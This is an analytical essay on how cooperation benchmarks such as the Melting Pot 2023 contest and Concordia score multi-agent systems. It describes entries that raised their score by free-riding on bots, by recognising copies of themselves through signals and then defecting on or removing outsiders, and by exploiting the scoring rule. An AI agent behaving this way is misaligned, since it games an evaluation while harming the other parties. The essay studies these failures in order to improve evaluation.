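Focal players can live off the bots' work without lowering social welfare. In Clean Up's scenario with altruistic bots, the focal players do best by never cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues say this is also the only way to maximize social welfare, because the bots clean enough and rarely eat apples themselves.

An agent can get a high score in this scenario if it would clean the river when necessary but has noticed that it isn't, or if it never cleans in any scenario. Both kinds of agent spend the episode in the orchard, so this scenario can't be used to distinguish them.

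Taking advantage of another player can even increase the sum of returns. In Chicken, a game that was not part of the contest, players choose between a soft strategy, "dove", and a tough one, "hawk". Two doves get 3 points each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2, so the total rises from 6 to 7 although the dove is worse off. By the contest's definition, the hawk has promoted social welfare. If welfare instead means the return of the worst-off player, it falls from 3 to 2. Trivedi and colleagues chose the sum for simplicity and say that other measures are also appealing.

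### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Other prisoner's dilemma scenarios use bots that start by cooperating and defect for the rest of the episode once a co-player has defected on them k times. Suppose the visitor meets each bot n times, with n at least as large as k. A visitor that always cooperates gets 3n points from each bot, while one that always defects gets 5 points in each of the first k encounters and 1 in each of the rest, or 5k + (n − k) in total. Cooperating scores higher only if n is greater than 2k.

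Against a bot that retaliates after one defection, the visitor needs at least three encounters for cooperation to score higher than defection. If the bot retaliates only after three defections, the visitor needs at least seven encounters. Retaliation that comes too late in the episode does not deter a defector.

In the scenario with one-strike bots, defecting also lowers the visitor's return indirectly. A bot that has switched to defecting defects on the other bots too, which makes them switch. If every pair meets twice, the visitor might find only three bots still cooperating and meet defectors in its other 11 encounters. Its return would then be (3 × 5) + 11, or 26, instead of the 42 it could have had by cooperating. In this case, cooperating leads to both a higher score and higher social welfare.

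If a bot retaliates only on the kth defection, the visitor can defect k − 1 times and cooperate from then on. This earns 3n + 2(k − 1) points, which is more than constant cooperation earns if k is at least 2. In the two-player version of the game, Agapiou and colleagues accept that defecting once on a two-strike bot would earn more points, but they advise against it because the bot might be the one-strike kind. That is good advice for an agent that has never played against the bots. The exploiter has practised with them and can learn exactly how many defections they allow, so the upper reference may reflect some exploitation even in scenarios designed to reward cooperation.

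### Cooperating only with one's own side

When focal players are the majority, they can do well by cooperating among themselves and defecting on everyone else. Scenario 1 of the prisoner's dilemma puts seven focal players with one bot that always cooperates. The table compares it with scenario 0, again assuming that every pair meets twice. "Focal" and "Bot" are returns per player.

| Focal players' behaviour | Scenario 0: Focal | Bot | Total | Scenario 1: Focal | Bot | Total |
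|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 42 | 42 | 336 | 42 | 42 | 336 |
| Cooperate with their own side, defect on bots | 70 | 36 | 322 | 46 | 0 | 322 |
| Defect on everyone | 70 | 36 | 322 | 22 | 0 | 154 |

In scenario 1, a population that defects on everyone scores much lower, because most of its encounters are between focal players. If it defects only on the bot, the focal return rises from 42 to 46 and the bot loses its entire return. In scenario 0, the visitor gains far more by defecting, but the loss is spread over seven bots that also earn points from one another, so each loses only a seventh of its return.

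At least two teams recognized this incentive. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in this game was to cooperate with focal players and defect on bots. Team rookie wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and either cooperate weakly with the bots or defect on them. Both teams had difficulty telling focal players from bots. MeltingTeam ran out of time to solve this problem and trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

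### How the winning entry played

The winning team, Marlshmallows, hand-coded its agents to tell each other from bots in Territory: Rooms. The agents began each episode by turning around and firing the beam that claims walls, and they assumed that any neighbour that didn't do this was a bot. Each agent could see only about half of the other players at the start, so two agents that first met later also had to fire the beam. The agents also assumed that a player was a bot if they saw it fire more than eight times, since an agent had only eight others to signal to.

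Once the agents knew which players were bots, they took walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots. From step 70, they also broke through some walls to reach others they could take. When a bot was within reach, an agent tried to get it into firing range while staying out of the bot's own range. It watched for the bot's shots so it could attack before the bot could fire again, and retreated when it was injured or could not yet fire again.

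Attacks in this game are especially harmful to the victim, because two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode and all its walls become unclaimed. Suppose eight focal players and one bot each hold a ninth of the walls. If the focal players remove the bot and divide its walls equally, each focal player's return rises by 12.5 percent and the bot's falls to zero. The total return stays the same if they destroy no walls in the process, and falls if they do.

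The way Marlshmallows discriminated varied by game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents collected defection tokens whenever they could see any, then met the nearest available player, friend or stranger. That would hurt a population whose members often meet one another, and it is consistent with the entry's low inferred ability in this game. In Clean Up, the agents assigned as cleaners left the river once they had recently seen two or three other players in the water, depending on the agent. This rule avoids unnecessary cleaning, but it also leaves the work to any bots that will do it.

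The *Appendix* describes a more deliberate version in another Clean Up scenario, where bots start cleaning after a focal player does. The focal players line up to recognize one another, clean just enough to get the bots started, and then eat apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues say the outcome is not necessarily antisocial. The river stays clean and the total number of apples may be high, though the bots do the cleaning.

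Agapiou and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, expected something like this. They write that in the public scenario with two focal players and five cautious bots, the focal players "can safely free-ride" once they have started the bots cleaning, because the bots then keep one another going. They don't explain how two focal players could trigger bots that wait for three cleaners. Presumably one of the bots has to start by chance.

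### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues examined the twelve best submissions to see whether such behaviour was common. They compared the focal returns with the bots' returns in the same episodes and watched videos of the games. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worst among hand-coded entries. In one Territory video, two focal players work together to remove the only bot in the game and then share the territory.

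The organizers concluded that the leading agents had specialized in raising the focal return and coordinating within their own group, but had failed to cooperate with the bots. The organizers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots. This was reasonable for agents that train only among themselves, because they gain nothing by recognizing a bot. But the organizers had not allowed for programmers who understood the scoring rule and hard-coded the distinction into their agents.

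The contest's rules made this easy. A team could submit a single agent, and the evaluator would put a copy of it in every focal place. The agents were not allowed to send messages, but any unusual movement could act as a signal, since copies of one program can all perform it at the same moment.

Hand-coded and trained agents were less clearly divided than the organizers' explanation suggests. Team Tess-v1 used reinforcement learning, but in Territory it gave its agents an extra reward of 1 for removing another player and only 0.75 for capturing a wall. Team rookie combined a trained network with hand-designed strategies. It thought Territory agents should be "extremely aggressive" and had them paint only certain walls at first, so they could recognize one another before invading other players' rooms.

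Hand-written rules could also produce more restrained agents. The entry from team monkey_king sought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and defected only after five defections against it. In Territory, its agents first painted their own rooms, retaliated when a neighbour painted over their walls, and waited by a damaged wall to stop an intruder. But after step 200, they invaded rooms that were mostly unclaimed and attacked anyone inside.

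Comparing focal and background returns gives good evidence that the score did not require agents to benefit the bots. It is weaker evidence that any particular team exploited them, because a low bot return can have several causes. Aggressive bots get low returns when focal players defend themselves, and idle bots in Territory get nothing no matter what the focal players do. In the public Territory scenarios with a single bot, the bot is either aggressive or idle. Trivedi and colleagues do not say which kind of bot the players in the video removed.

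*Beyond the high score* reached a similar conclusion to the organizers' analysis. It found that top entries tended to do best in scenarios that demanded little prosocial ability, while some lower-ranked agents were more cooperative. A high score can also reflect skill unrelated to cooperation or exploitation, such as finding a short path to an apple.

The organizers' lesson for future contests was that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal return alone. They recommend checking the bots' returns for "side effects", meaning harm that the focal players cause to others but don't suffer themselves.

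### Defences of the score

One defence is that harming a co-player can be part of cooperation. The contest announcement lists punishing defectors among the cooperative behaviours that agents need. In Commons Harvest: Open, for example, two bots take so many apples that whole patches may die. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal players should harvest with restraint and zap bots that come too close. The bots may get fewer apples as a result, but the total can rise because the patches stay alive.

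Agents also have to protect themselves. Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate but are "not too exploitable by antisocial others". The definition also requires an agent to reach its goals with a wide range of co-players, and an agent that kept cooperating with every defector would not meet that requirement.

Self-protection can still reduce social welfare as the contest defines it. In scenario 2 of the prisoner's dilemma, six focal players meet two bots that always defect. Under the same assumption of two encounters per pair, focal players that cooperate with everyone get 30 points each and the bots get 62 each, for a total of 304. If the focal players defect only on the bots, they get 34 each, the bots get 14 each, and the total falls to 232. Few people would call this exploitative, although the focal players score higher and the total is lower. The bots never learn from punishment,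 so punishing them has no long-term benefit to make up for the lost points.

This defence covers defecting on aggressors and free riders, but not on bots that always cooperate. Those bots have done nothing to deserve punishment. An agent that defects on them might still be acting sensibly if it can't identify them, but its high score doesn't show that it cooperates.

A second defence is that the mix of scenarios matters more than any single one. Defection scores well against bots that never retaliate, but a population that always defects will score badly among its own members and against bots that keep retaliating after a defection. The table gives the focal return for the four scenarios worked out above.

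| Focal players' behaviour | Visit seven cooperators | Host one cooperator | Visit seven one-strike bots | Host two defectors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 42 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 39 |
| Defect on everyone | 70 | 22 | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Cooperate only with their own side | 70 | 46 | 26 | 34 | 44 |

The mix penalizes indiscriminate defection. In practice, MeltingTeam also found that pure cooperation generally gave a higher mean focal return across scenarios than pure defection. But a population that can recognize its own members does better than either. The best population would also distinguish between bots, defecting on those that never retaliate and cooperating with those that do, and its mean would be 48.

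The mix of bots also affects which policy is best for a visitor that doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose its seven co-players are either all unconditional cooperators or all one-strike bots. The visitor gets 42 points if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets 70 from the first kind and 26 from the second, so defecting is the better bet only if the chance of meeting the first kind is above 36 percent. The organizers can therefore make cooperation the best policy for an uninformed visitor by including enough bots that retaliate, but this doesn't work for an agent that identifies the bots quickly. The choice of P matters so much in the formula for cooperative intelligence because the mix of scenarios determines whether the best available strategy is cooperation or exploitation.

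### Concordia's stricter premise

Smith and colleagues say that the protocol for the 2024 Concordia contest uses only settings in which an agent does well "if (and only if)" it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. If that condition holds, an agent can't reach a high score through exploitation alone.

They also proposed a different score: the share of all players, bots included, whose strategies are cooperative together. To use it, a scenario's designers must first divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. For the visitor among seven cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, this score would be 8/8, or 1, if the visitor cooperated and 7/8, or 0.875, if it defected. The focal return, by contrast, is higher if the visitor defects.

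This approach avoids comparing one player's gains with another's, but it requires designers to know in advance which strategies are cooperative. That is easy when a player has two options and much harder when it can haggle, make promises or organize a strike in ordinary language. Some strategies also don't fit neatly into either class, such as cooperating with friends but defecting on one stranger. A player that refuses to cooperate with a persistent defector may be enforcing a norm, but the score will fall if the designers count its refusal as non-cooperative.

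The bots' behaviour also affects the score. With six focal players and two bots that always defect, the score can't exceed 0.75. With altruistic bots, much of the score is guaranteed regardless of what the focal players do. Evaluators would again need reference values to separate the focal players' contribution from the bots'.

Smith and colleagues describe the protocol as an ideal, but the contest used individual returns. A language model scored each agent based on what happened in the simulation, and the organizers treated these as cooperation scores because they believed that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well. The contest therefore depended on the "only if" premise, as the Melting Pot contest had. Smith and colleagues write that defection "typically" reduced an agent's own performance, not that it always did. They also included some populations that offered no opportunity to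 cooperate, to test whether agents could adapt. The scenarios also contained opportunities to exploit other players' irrational behaviour.

Some participants looked for such opportunities. peace_agent was meant to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated plans in a modified form. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself, and Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. This time, recognizing allies brought no obvious advantage, as Secret AIgent came 20th and Sherlock 23rd of the 26 agents in the first-round Elo ranking. A better version of the idea might still succeed under the same scoring rule, because all the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model that often failed to carry out the strategy the agents' designers had in mind.

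Some direct evidence links higher returns to cooperation in Concordia. Smith and colleagues had a language model read the agents' dialogue and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, and reported that these ratings correlated with higher returns. But the ratings may partly reflect polite negotiation, and a manipulative agent can be polite. In a survey after the contest, some participants complained that the evaluation metrics did not always match their idea of cooperation.

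## Does a high score show only general competence?

An agent can also score well without cooperating with its co-players or exploiting them, by moving, collecting and timing its actions well in a scenario that requires no social skill. Territory: Rooms has two public scenarios close to this. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists one in which a bot that does nothing visits the focal players, and another in which the focal players visit a population of such bots. An idle bot can't return a favour or follow a convention, so the score depends mostly on how quickly the focal players claim walls and whether they leave one another alone.

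In most scenarios, the score reflects both competence and social behaviour. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has to collect tokens and find a partner before each encounter, so a skilful player has more encounters. Suppose two visitors are tested separately, each with seven unconditional cooperators. One always cooperates and has 20 encounters, while the other always defects and has 12. With the simplified payoffs used earlier, the first earns 20 × 3 points and the second earns 12 × 5, so both score 60 despite differing in skill and social behaviour.

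An evaluator could distinguish general competence from social ability by recording the number of encounters and the points per encounter separately. The number of encounters mostly reflects competence, and the points per encounter reflect the choice between cooperating and defecting. Few games allow this separation, so evaluators usually have to compare scenarios instead. If an agent's lead over its rivals is as large in scenarios with no social demands as in scenarios with many, competence is enough to explain it. If the agent leads only when co-players reciprocate, that suggests social ability, unless the bots' returns fall as the agent's return rises.

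### From tags to abilities

*Beyond the high score* makes this comparison with a statistical model called a *measurement layout*. The contest organizers had labelled each of the 51 held-out scenarios with 16 yes-or-no *tags*, which mark whether the scenario demands a social ability such as reciprocity or convention following. The model uses the tags and scores to estimate each entry's abilities. If an entry does much worse whenever a tag is present, the model gives it a low value for the matching ability.

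Each entry has one ability, θ, for every demand, and a single *base chance*, ρ, for demands that are absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. For scenario i and demand j, let δᵢⱼ be 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. The entry's partial result on that demand is

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ.

This equals θⱼ when the demand is present and ρ when it is absent. The final model has seven demands, and the predicted score is the product of the seven partial results:

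Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇.

Because the results are multiplied, an entry with no ability to reciprocate has a low predicted score wherever reciprocity is needed, however strong its other abilities are. Actual scores scatter around the prediction. The model describes them with a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1:

pᵢ ~ Beta(Λᵢν, (1 − Λᵢ)ν).

The larger ν is, the closer the scores lie to Λᵢ. The researchers started by assuming that every value of an ability was equally likely and that a high base chance was more likely than a low one. They then estimated θ, ρ and ν for each entry separately, using that entry's scores.

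The paper describes ρ as the chance of success when no demands are present. But its equations include a factor of ρ for every absent demand, so the predicted score in a scenario with no tags is ρ⁷. A small difference in ρ therefore makes a large difference to the predicted score.

### One scenario with two demands

The table below compares two entries, using the paper's average estimates. One is from Team 1, whose entries were among the higher-scoring. The other, from Team 10, was one of eight weaker entries that the organizers tested for 20 episodes per scenario instead of 80. The example scenario has two tags, reciprocity and convention following, so five of the seven partial results are ρ.

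| | Team 1 entry | Team 10 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance (ρ) | 0.837 | 0.760 |
| Reciprocity (θ₁) | 0.416 | 0.651 |
| Convention following (θ₂) | 0.570 | 0.733 |
| Predicted score with no tags (ρ⁷) | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Predicted score with both tags (ρ⁵ × θ₁ × θ₂) | 0.10 | 0.12 |

These predictions use the twice-normalized contest scores, so 0.29 is not necessarily a poor result. Team 1's entry has twice the predicted score of Team 10's when there are no tags, but a slightly lower one when both tags are present.

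### What the profiles showed

The researchers averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes. This gave 816 data points per entry (16 per scenario), except for the eight weaker entries, which had 204 each. They fitted the model to 80 percent of these points and tested its predictions on the rest.

They also cut the 16 tags to seven by removing three that duplicated other tags and six that were not associated with lower scores. The remaining seven were reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, being a visitor, and "prosocial newcomers".

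For comparison, the researchers trained three *assessors*, models that predict an entry's score from the tags without estimating any abilities. One was a linear regression. The other two, XGBoost and TabPFN, can also learn how tags interact, and they predicted scores slightly better than the measurement layout did. The researchers still prefer the layout for explaining results, because an assessor's internal weights depend on the mix of tasks in its training data, whereas an ability should be a property of the agent.

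Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, but their social abilities were not consistently higher. Some lower-scoring entries had much higher values for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders, and some had higher values for prosocial newcomers. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure.

The paper suggests that some leading entries succeeded through general competence or by completing tasks in ways that didn't require these abilities, and that they may have specialized in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. The hand-coded winner fits this description, but several entries that used learning also had high base chances.

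### How far the profiles support this

The link between base chance and score is partly built into the model. Many tags are rare, so the base chance ρ appears several times in most predictions, and an entry with high scores overall will almost always have a high base chance. It is more informative that the leaders' social abilities were not also higher.

The model can produce that pattern even when two entries do equally well in a social scenario. Suppose the Team 1 and Team 10 entries both score 0.15 in scenarios where reciprocity is the only tag. The predicted score is ρ⁶ × θ, so a score of 0.15 requires a reciprocity value (θ) of 0.44 for Team 1 and 0.78 for Team 10. The Team 10 entry appears much better at reciprocity because it reached the same score with a lower base chance.

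This correction makes sense if the base chance measures a skill that helps in every game. It is misleading if the Team 1 entry's high base chance comes from a trick that works only in Territory: Rooms. The trick brings the entry no points in the prisoner's dilemma, but its ordinary score there would still count as a sign of weak reciprocity in the model. The researchers did not include the four games in the model because they lacked data, and they acknowledge that this could bias the ability estimates.

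Their choice of tags also favours the conclusion. They kept only tags that went with lower scores among the 18 stronger entries, because a demand should make a scenario harder. This drops the social demands that the stronger entries handled well. A scenario with only dropped tags then counts as having no demands, so success in it raises an entry's base chance instead of a social ability. The researchers say that the dropped tags might represent important abilities, but that they had too little data to include them.

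Some of the remaining ability labels are uncertain because certain abilities always appeared together. Time pressure appeared in exactly the same scenarios as partner choice and ostracism, and teaching in the same ones as sanctioning, so an entry with a high value for teaching might instead be good at sanctioning. Being a visitor is a role rather than a social skill. The Team 1 entry's value for it is 0.974, higher than its base chance, so its predicted score rises from 0.29 to 0.33 when the visitor tag is added to a scenario with no other tags. That could reflect skill at fitting in, but a visitor can also do well by defecting on bots that always cooperate.

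The estimates are less certain than their intervals suggest. The 94 percent interval for the base chance runs from 0.831 to 0.842 for the Team 1 entry and is twice as wide for the Team 10 entry, which played a quarter as many episodes. But both entries faced the same 51 scenarios. If only three scenarios have a certain tag, running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how an entry does in those three, but not of how it would do in other scenarios that require the same ability.

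The test of the predictions has a similar limit. The researchers divided the five-episode blocks at random, so nearly every scenario contributed blocks to both the training and the test data. The test therefore shows that the model can predict further episodes of scenarios it was fitted to, but not that it can predict scores in new scenarios.

Even on this easier test, predictions for several entries were poor. The paper therefore interprets only profiles with an R² above 0.25, meaning the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test scores. This is a reasonable precaution, but it still leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained in the profiles that passed. The two-entry example comes from the appendix of full estimates, which also includes entries that fell below the cutoff.

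Competence is therefore only one explanation for a high base chance. An entry could also get one by removing a lone bot in a Territory scenario with none of the seven tags, or by using a social skill whose tag the researchers dropped. Reference returns that are too low in untagged scenarios would also raise the base chance. The profiles suggest that the leaders gained little of their advantage from the seven retained demands, but they don't show where it came from.

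### The contest's earlier profiles

In the contest report, the organizers had already published simpler profiles of eight entries. According to the *Appendix*, these used eight features of each scenario as demands: the four games, resident mode, visitor mode, defence and flexibility. The model behind the profiles subtracted each demand from the matching ability, converted each difference to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplied the results. It had no separate base chance.

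An XGBoost assessor trained on the same features, plus the identity of the entry, relied most on visitor mode, Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. The last two are games, which is a reason to doubt profiles that leave the games out.

The earlier study used a harder test. It had one average score per scenario and held out a tenth of the scores, so the model had to predict scores in scenarios it had not been fitted to. But this held out only about five of the 51 scenarios per entry, and the organizers repeated the test just three times.

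They compared the mean squared error of three methods. The simplest always uses an entry's mean score in the training data as its prediction. The averages in their table do not match the values in its eight rows.

| Method | Printed average error | Average of the eight rows |
|---|---|---|
| Entry's mean training score | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| XGBoost assessor | 0.012 | 0.013 |

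The last two differences are small, but the first affects how useful the layout appears. That difference would disappear if the simplest method's error for one weak entry were 0.012 instead of the printed 0.120, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. If the rows are correct, the layout cut the average error by about half. If 0.120 is a misprint, the layout cut the average error by just over a third and did no better than the simplest method for that entry. The layout also did no better for one other entry, where both errors were 0.017.

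The layout beat the simplest method on average under either reading, so the features carry some information about performance. But the assessor's error was half the layout's, which suggests that scores depend on combinations of features that the layout doesn't capture.

### Tags fixed before the contest

The Concordia contest for language-model agents avoided one of these problems. Smith and colleagues report that the designers tagged each task with the abilities they expected it to require while they were building the tasks, before anyone had submitted an agent. The results therefore could not influence the tags.

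Most tags were associated with lower scores. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each reduced the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark tests the cooperative abilities it was designed to test.

Fixing the tags in advance makes that conclusion more credible, but the effect of a tag is still hard to separate from the effect of the substrate, because the designers tagged whole substrates and there were only five. Persuasion applied to every substrate except Haggling, where merchants negotiate prices, so its apparent effect might only mean that Haggling was easier. Coordination, hidden information and social networks applied only to Pub Coordination, where friends try to agree on a pub, so we can't tell from scores alone which of the three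 made that substrate hard.

A task can also be hard for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The agents' small language model sometimes produced irrelevant output, and a long or confusing scenario would lower scores whether or not it required persuasion.

When Smith and colleagues built ability profiles for individual agents, they again kept only tags associated with lower scores. They interpreted only profiles with an R² of at least 0.35, a stricter threshold than the Melting Pot study used. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational-agent baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The model also included the substrate and the resident or visitor role. But each substrate determines all of its tags, so including substrates in the model can't show whether an agent is good at persuasion or just good at the four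 settings that involve it.

### Self-play and solo play

Evaluators could learn more from direct experiments than from tags. The simplest experiment compares an agent's score in a scenario with its return in *self-play*, where it plays only with copies of itself or its training partners. Smith and colleagues write that the Concordia contest ran agents both in self-play and with other agents, so the comparison is practical for a contest.

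In Clean Up, A3C agents collected many apples when playing with bots that clean the river, but none when playing only with each other. They could collect apples but depended on others to clean the river, so their high score with the bots required competence but not cooperation.

Self-play scores can depend on cooperation as well as competence. In Clean Up, A3C's return was 0.0 because its agents failed to share the cleaning, not because they moved slowly or aimed badly. A better control would put one focal player on the map alone, where it has nobody to cooperate with or exploit. Designers might have to slow the pollution in Clean Up so that one player could keep up. They could then check how much of an agent's lead over its rivals remained when it played alone.

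### Fixed policies

As another control, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) compares learning agents with policies that never react to anyone. The benchmark has 20 games in which each player repeatedly chooses how much of its resources to invest in cooperation. The reference policies include 101 that each invest a fixed share, from 0 to 100 percent. They also include a random policy and tit-for-tat, which matches the partner's last level of cooperation.

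In all five games about collective effort, a learning algorithm called ISAC beat the best constant policy, but only by 0.62 to 1.29 percent. Players that ignored one another could therefore have earned about 99 percent of ISAC's return. A high score in these games is almost no evidence that an agent can adapt to its partners.

A high score could still be evidence of cooperation. ISAC settled on investing 35 to 45 percent of its resources, but whether that is cooperation depends on how much a purely selfish player would invest. The comparison with constant policies shows how much of a return depends on reacting to others, but an agent can cooperate without reacting to anyone.

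Melting Pot evaluators could run the same check by putting simple scripted agents in the focal places, such as one that always cleans or one that always defects. In the four prisoner's dilemma scenarios compared earlier, always cooperating averaged 39 points and always defecting averaged 33. If the number of encounters is the same, a population that averages 44 must be treating some co-players differently from others. The population in that example did so by defecting on outsiders, so beating every fixed policy doesn't prove cooperation either.

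### Auditing the game and the agent

Pant and Yu also propose a *behavioural audit* to distinguish agents that earn similar returns in different ways. In its first part, all players invest the same share, and then one player halves its investment while the others continue as before. The change counts as exploitative if that player gains and the others lose.

The audit gave the same results for every algorithm because it uses fixed actions instead of the trained agents' own choices. It therefore measures whether the game rewards exploitation, not how the agents behave. Melting Pot's designers could use a similar test to assign tags, so that a scenario's reciprocity tag would depend on whether defecting lowers a player's return there rather than on the designer's judgement.

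The second part tests the timing of defection. One player cooperates for part of an episode and then stops, while the others keep investing half of their resources. None of the 504 tests with a sudden switch was exploitative. A gradual reduction near the end was exploitative in six of the 20 games, but it raised the player's return by at most 0.41 percent.

Pant and Yu conclude that ISAC did not beat the constant policies by exploiting its partners over time. The audit supports this only indirectly, because it tested scripted forms of defection and not ISAC's own behaviour.

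An evaluator could audit the agents themselves by changing what their co-players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bot could cooperate for the first half of the episode and defect for the second, while the evaluator records which tokens the focal player collects in each half. An agent that reciprocates would collect more tokens for defecting once it noticed the switch, whereas an agent that is only good at collecting tokens and finding partners would not change which tokens it collects.

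## Reporting the welfare of the other players

Audits of this kind need extra episodes, but evaluators can see how the bots fared from the episodes they already run. Melting Pot's designers deliberately left the bots' returns out of the main score. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they wanted one clear measure for comparing algorithms, and that many other reasonable-sounding measures do not work across the whole suite.

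Their example is the total return of all players, which would make every algorithm tie in a zero-sum game. The bots' mean return in such a game would differ between algorithms, but it would add no information to the focal score. If m focal players average R and n bots average B, then mR + nB = 0, so B = −mR/n.

This objection applies to only part of the suite. Most Melting Pot scenarios mix shared and conflicting interests, and none of the four games in the 2023 contest is zero-sum. In Clean Up, for example, the players' total reward depends heavily on how much they clean.

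The wish for a single measure is a better argument for leaving out the bots' returns, but a benchmark can rank algorithms by one measure and still report both. Ranking by both would require deciding how much the bots' returns count, because one algorithm may have a higher focal return than its rival but leave the bots with less.

The designers recommend secondary measures, such as the bots' returns, for deciding whether trained agents are suitable for practical use. They treat the bots as stand-ins for people who would have to live with the agents, so a fall in the bots' returns could be an early sign of harm. Trivedi and colleagues repeated the recommendation after the contest, in which high focal returns often came with low returns for the bots.

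Bots are imperfect stand-ins for people. The designers trained many of them on special rewards, but the bots' returns count the game's own points. The altruistic bots in Clean Up collect few apples because their training rewarded cleaning, so their low returns don't show that anyone mistreated them. Bots also don't learn during a test, so their returns can't reflect how people may stop cooperating or leave when a newcomer takes advantage of them.

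### The bots' mean return and its distribution

The background per-capita return is the same calculation as the focal one, applied to the bots. If the n bots have returns B₁ to Bₙ,

B = (1/n) × (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ).

Suppose four bots in Clean Up collect 12 apples each. B is 12, and it would also be 12 if one bot collected 48 apples and the others none. To tell these cases apart, Leibo and colleagues also calculated an *equality index*. Let bᵢ be bot i's return, or 0 if that return is negative. Then

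Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |bᵢ − bⱼ|) / (2n × Σᵢ bᵢ).

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Its numerator adds up the differences in what the bots earn, counting each pair twice. If all the bots earn the same, the differences are 0 and Q is 1.

When one bot collects all 48 apples, its return differs from each of the other three by 48, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 48, or 288. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 48, or 384. Q is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. Leibo and colleagues write that the index is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/n, where n is the number of bots. The lowest possible value is 0.5 with two bots and 0.08 with twelve, so the index is not comparable between scenarios with different numbers of bots.

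*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by using 2(n − 1) in the denominator instead of 2n. The example then gives 1 − 288/288 = 0, and the result is 0 whenever only one player earns anything, however many players there are.

Replacing negative returns with 0 also hides losses. Three bots with returns of 10, 10 and −30 have the same index, 0.67, as three with 10, 10 and 0. This matters in Coins and Allelopathic Harvest, where players can finish with negative returns. If no bot has a positive return, the index is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

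Equality can be high even when players are doing poorly. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a harvesting game in which apples stop growing back if players take too many. Purely selfish agents had the highest equality, 0.99, but earned 0.49 points per step between them. Agents that gave weight to each other's rewards and to fairness had slightly lower equality, 0.96, and earned 0.72.

The index comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), in which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives. They reported the index alongside the total reward, how late in the episode players collected reward, and how seldom players removed one another from the game.

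### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues used the bots' mean return and the equality index to compare each learning algorithm with its prosocial variant. On average, the bots earned more when they played with the prosocial variant. The researchers did not find this surprising, because the prosocial agents had trained to raise the whole group's reward.

The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, which the prosocial variants had never learned to play well enough to be good partners. This is probably because an agent that shares in the group's reward can learn to leave the work to others.

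The prosocial variants usually did not make the bots' returns less equal. In Chicken, however, they greatly raised the bots' mean return and slightly increased inequality. Leibo and colleagues think this happened because the prosocial agents added cooperators to the game, but not every bot could find one to team up with or exploit.

However, the prosocial variants did worse overall than the ordinary versions on focal return, the main score, so whether prosocial training looks like an improvement depends on whose returns the evaluator reports.

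The bots can also gain because the focal agents are weak. In the games Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial variants of OPRE and A3C did well with their training partners but scored close to random in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. A high background return is therefore a good sign only if the focal return is also reasonable.

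The researchers left zero-sum games out of the analysis because they saw nothing to measure when the focal players can only gain at the bots' expense. They also left out resident-mode scenarios, because these have too few bots for a good sample.

Excluding resident mode makes sense for the equality index, which is always 1 for a lone bot with a positive return. It is less necessary for the mean return, because an evaluator can get a better estimate by running more episodes. Excluding resident mode also leaves out the scenarios where focal players can most easily gang up on a bot, as two of them did in the 2023 contest when they removed the only bot from a Territory game.

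### Sum, minimum or product

Besides reporting the mean and the equality index separately, an evaluator can combine all the returns into one measure of welfare. Three measures are common:

- *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the returns. The contest's definition of cooperative intelligence used this measure.
- *Rawlsian welfare*, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the return of the worst-off player.
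- *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the returns.

The table applies them to three invented groups of three players.

| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Product | Equality index (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 3 | 48 | 0.94 |
| 9, 9, 2 | 20 | 2 | 162 | 0.77 |

The sum ranks 6, 6, 0 above 4, 4, 3, although one player gets nothing. The minimum and the product both rank 4, 4, 3 higher. But the minimum also ranks 4, 4, 3 above 9, 9, 2, because it depends only on the worst-off player. The product ranks 9, 9, 2 higher, because two players' large gains outweigh the third's small loss.

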